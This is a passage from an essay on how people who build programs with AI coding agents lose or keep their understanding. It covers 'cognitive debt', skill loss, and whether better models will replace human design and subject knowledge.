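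The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little, but the pattern agrees with other results. Qiao and colleagues found that students who understood the code better looked back at what they had just written 4.7 times as often as those who understood it less. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, though the file-by-file group also began with somewhat more knowledge.

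Records of everyday use, like Anthropic's sessions, are a poor guide to how people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that most of the people in such records already have the skills they are using. If an experienced programmer works well with an agent, we can't infer much from that about what a beginner would learn by working the same way.

### Cognitive debt

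Programmers have begun to use the term *cognitive debt* for the gap between how well people understand a program and how well they need to understand it for their work. As with technical debt, the problems come later, when something breaks and nobody knows how that part works. Unlike a borrower who knows the amount owed, a team may not find out how much it has forgotten until it needs to make a difficult change.

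The architects and academics in the discussion led by van Heesch and colleagues saw cognitive debt as a serious risk. The researchers describe three ways in which it builds up:

- People accept a plausible decision without understanding the reasons for it.
- They do think about a decision, but too briefly to remember it.
- They slip into fly-by approval, out of routine.

Suppose the designer glances at the plan for 20 seconds and approves the rule for moving a booking. The code is correct, but when a member disputes a fee three weeks later, the designer has to ask the agent to explain the rule. The explanation may be right, but the designer can no longer check it against their own understanding.

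Designers can also lose skills. A designer who understands the booking program perfectly may still become worse at finding bugs because an agent always does it. One participant compared this to aviation, where pilots have to fly by hand for a certain amount of time. Some participants therefore kept certain tasks for themselves, while others saw no reason to do work an agent could do. Another worry was that junior programmers now ask an AI instead of an experienced colleague, so less knowledge passes between people.

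The group measured none of this. Of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts, and most rated themselves novices or intermediates with AI tools. The group's account of how understanding fades is plausible and fits the experiments, but it doesn't show how quickly the debt grows or how often it causes trouble.

The participants agreed that people should look most closely at decisions that are uncertain and hard to reverse, so the designer can concentrate on the same risky parts as in code review. Once a week, the designer could try to explain from memory how a booking becomes a charge, then read the code for any step they can't explain.

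Just knowing that they will have to explain something may help people remember it. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which relying on an external aid made people's memory worse, but the harm almost disappeared when people knew a memory test was coming.

### Whether better models will supply what people lack

Some people expect this problem to disappear as models improve. In Anthropic's data, intermediate users already do almost as well as experts, and people outside software do almost as well as programmers. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described doing work they couldn't have done before. If models keep improving, perhaps nobody will need to know about composables or simultaneous bookings. Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks, which would mean that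 models had begun to supply the judgment users now bring.

Others think that better models make human judgment more important. The Microsoft survey argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to provide the missing judgment. A more capable agent also does more with each instruction. If an instruction rests on a mistake about the club, the agent may build a whole fee system on that mistake before anyone checks.

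These views are easier to weigh separately for each kind of knowledge. Models can already read an unfamiliar program far faster than a person, so designers will probably need to know much less about the code themselves, except for the reasons behind it that nobody recorded. Knowledge of a model's errors goes out of date quickly, and Velichko's may already have. Designers will have to keep relearning it for as long as models make mistakes.

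It is harder to predict how long designers will need design knowledge. Models can use the standard techniques, and Claude used a composable well once Velichko named it, but it didn't choose one by itself. Even the best recent models still let a program's structure get worse over repeated changes. If models learn to anticipate later changes, designers will need much less of this knowledge. For now, someone who lacks it takes a real risk with any program that has to last.

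Subject knowledge seems the least likely to be replaced by better models, though some of it could be. A better model could ask on the first day whether every court has lights, and would probably think of many questions that the designer would miss. But only the secretary knows some of the answers, and others don't exist until the club makes a decision. A designer with only a few hours a week to learn may therefore learn more from an afternoon watching the secretary handle bookings than from another afternoon reading code.
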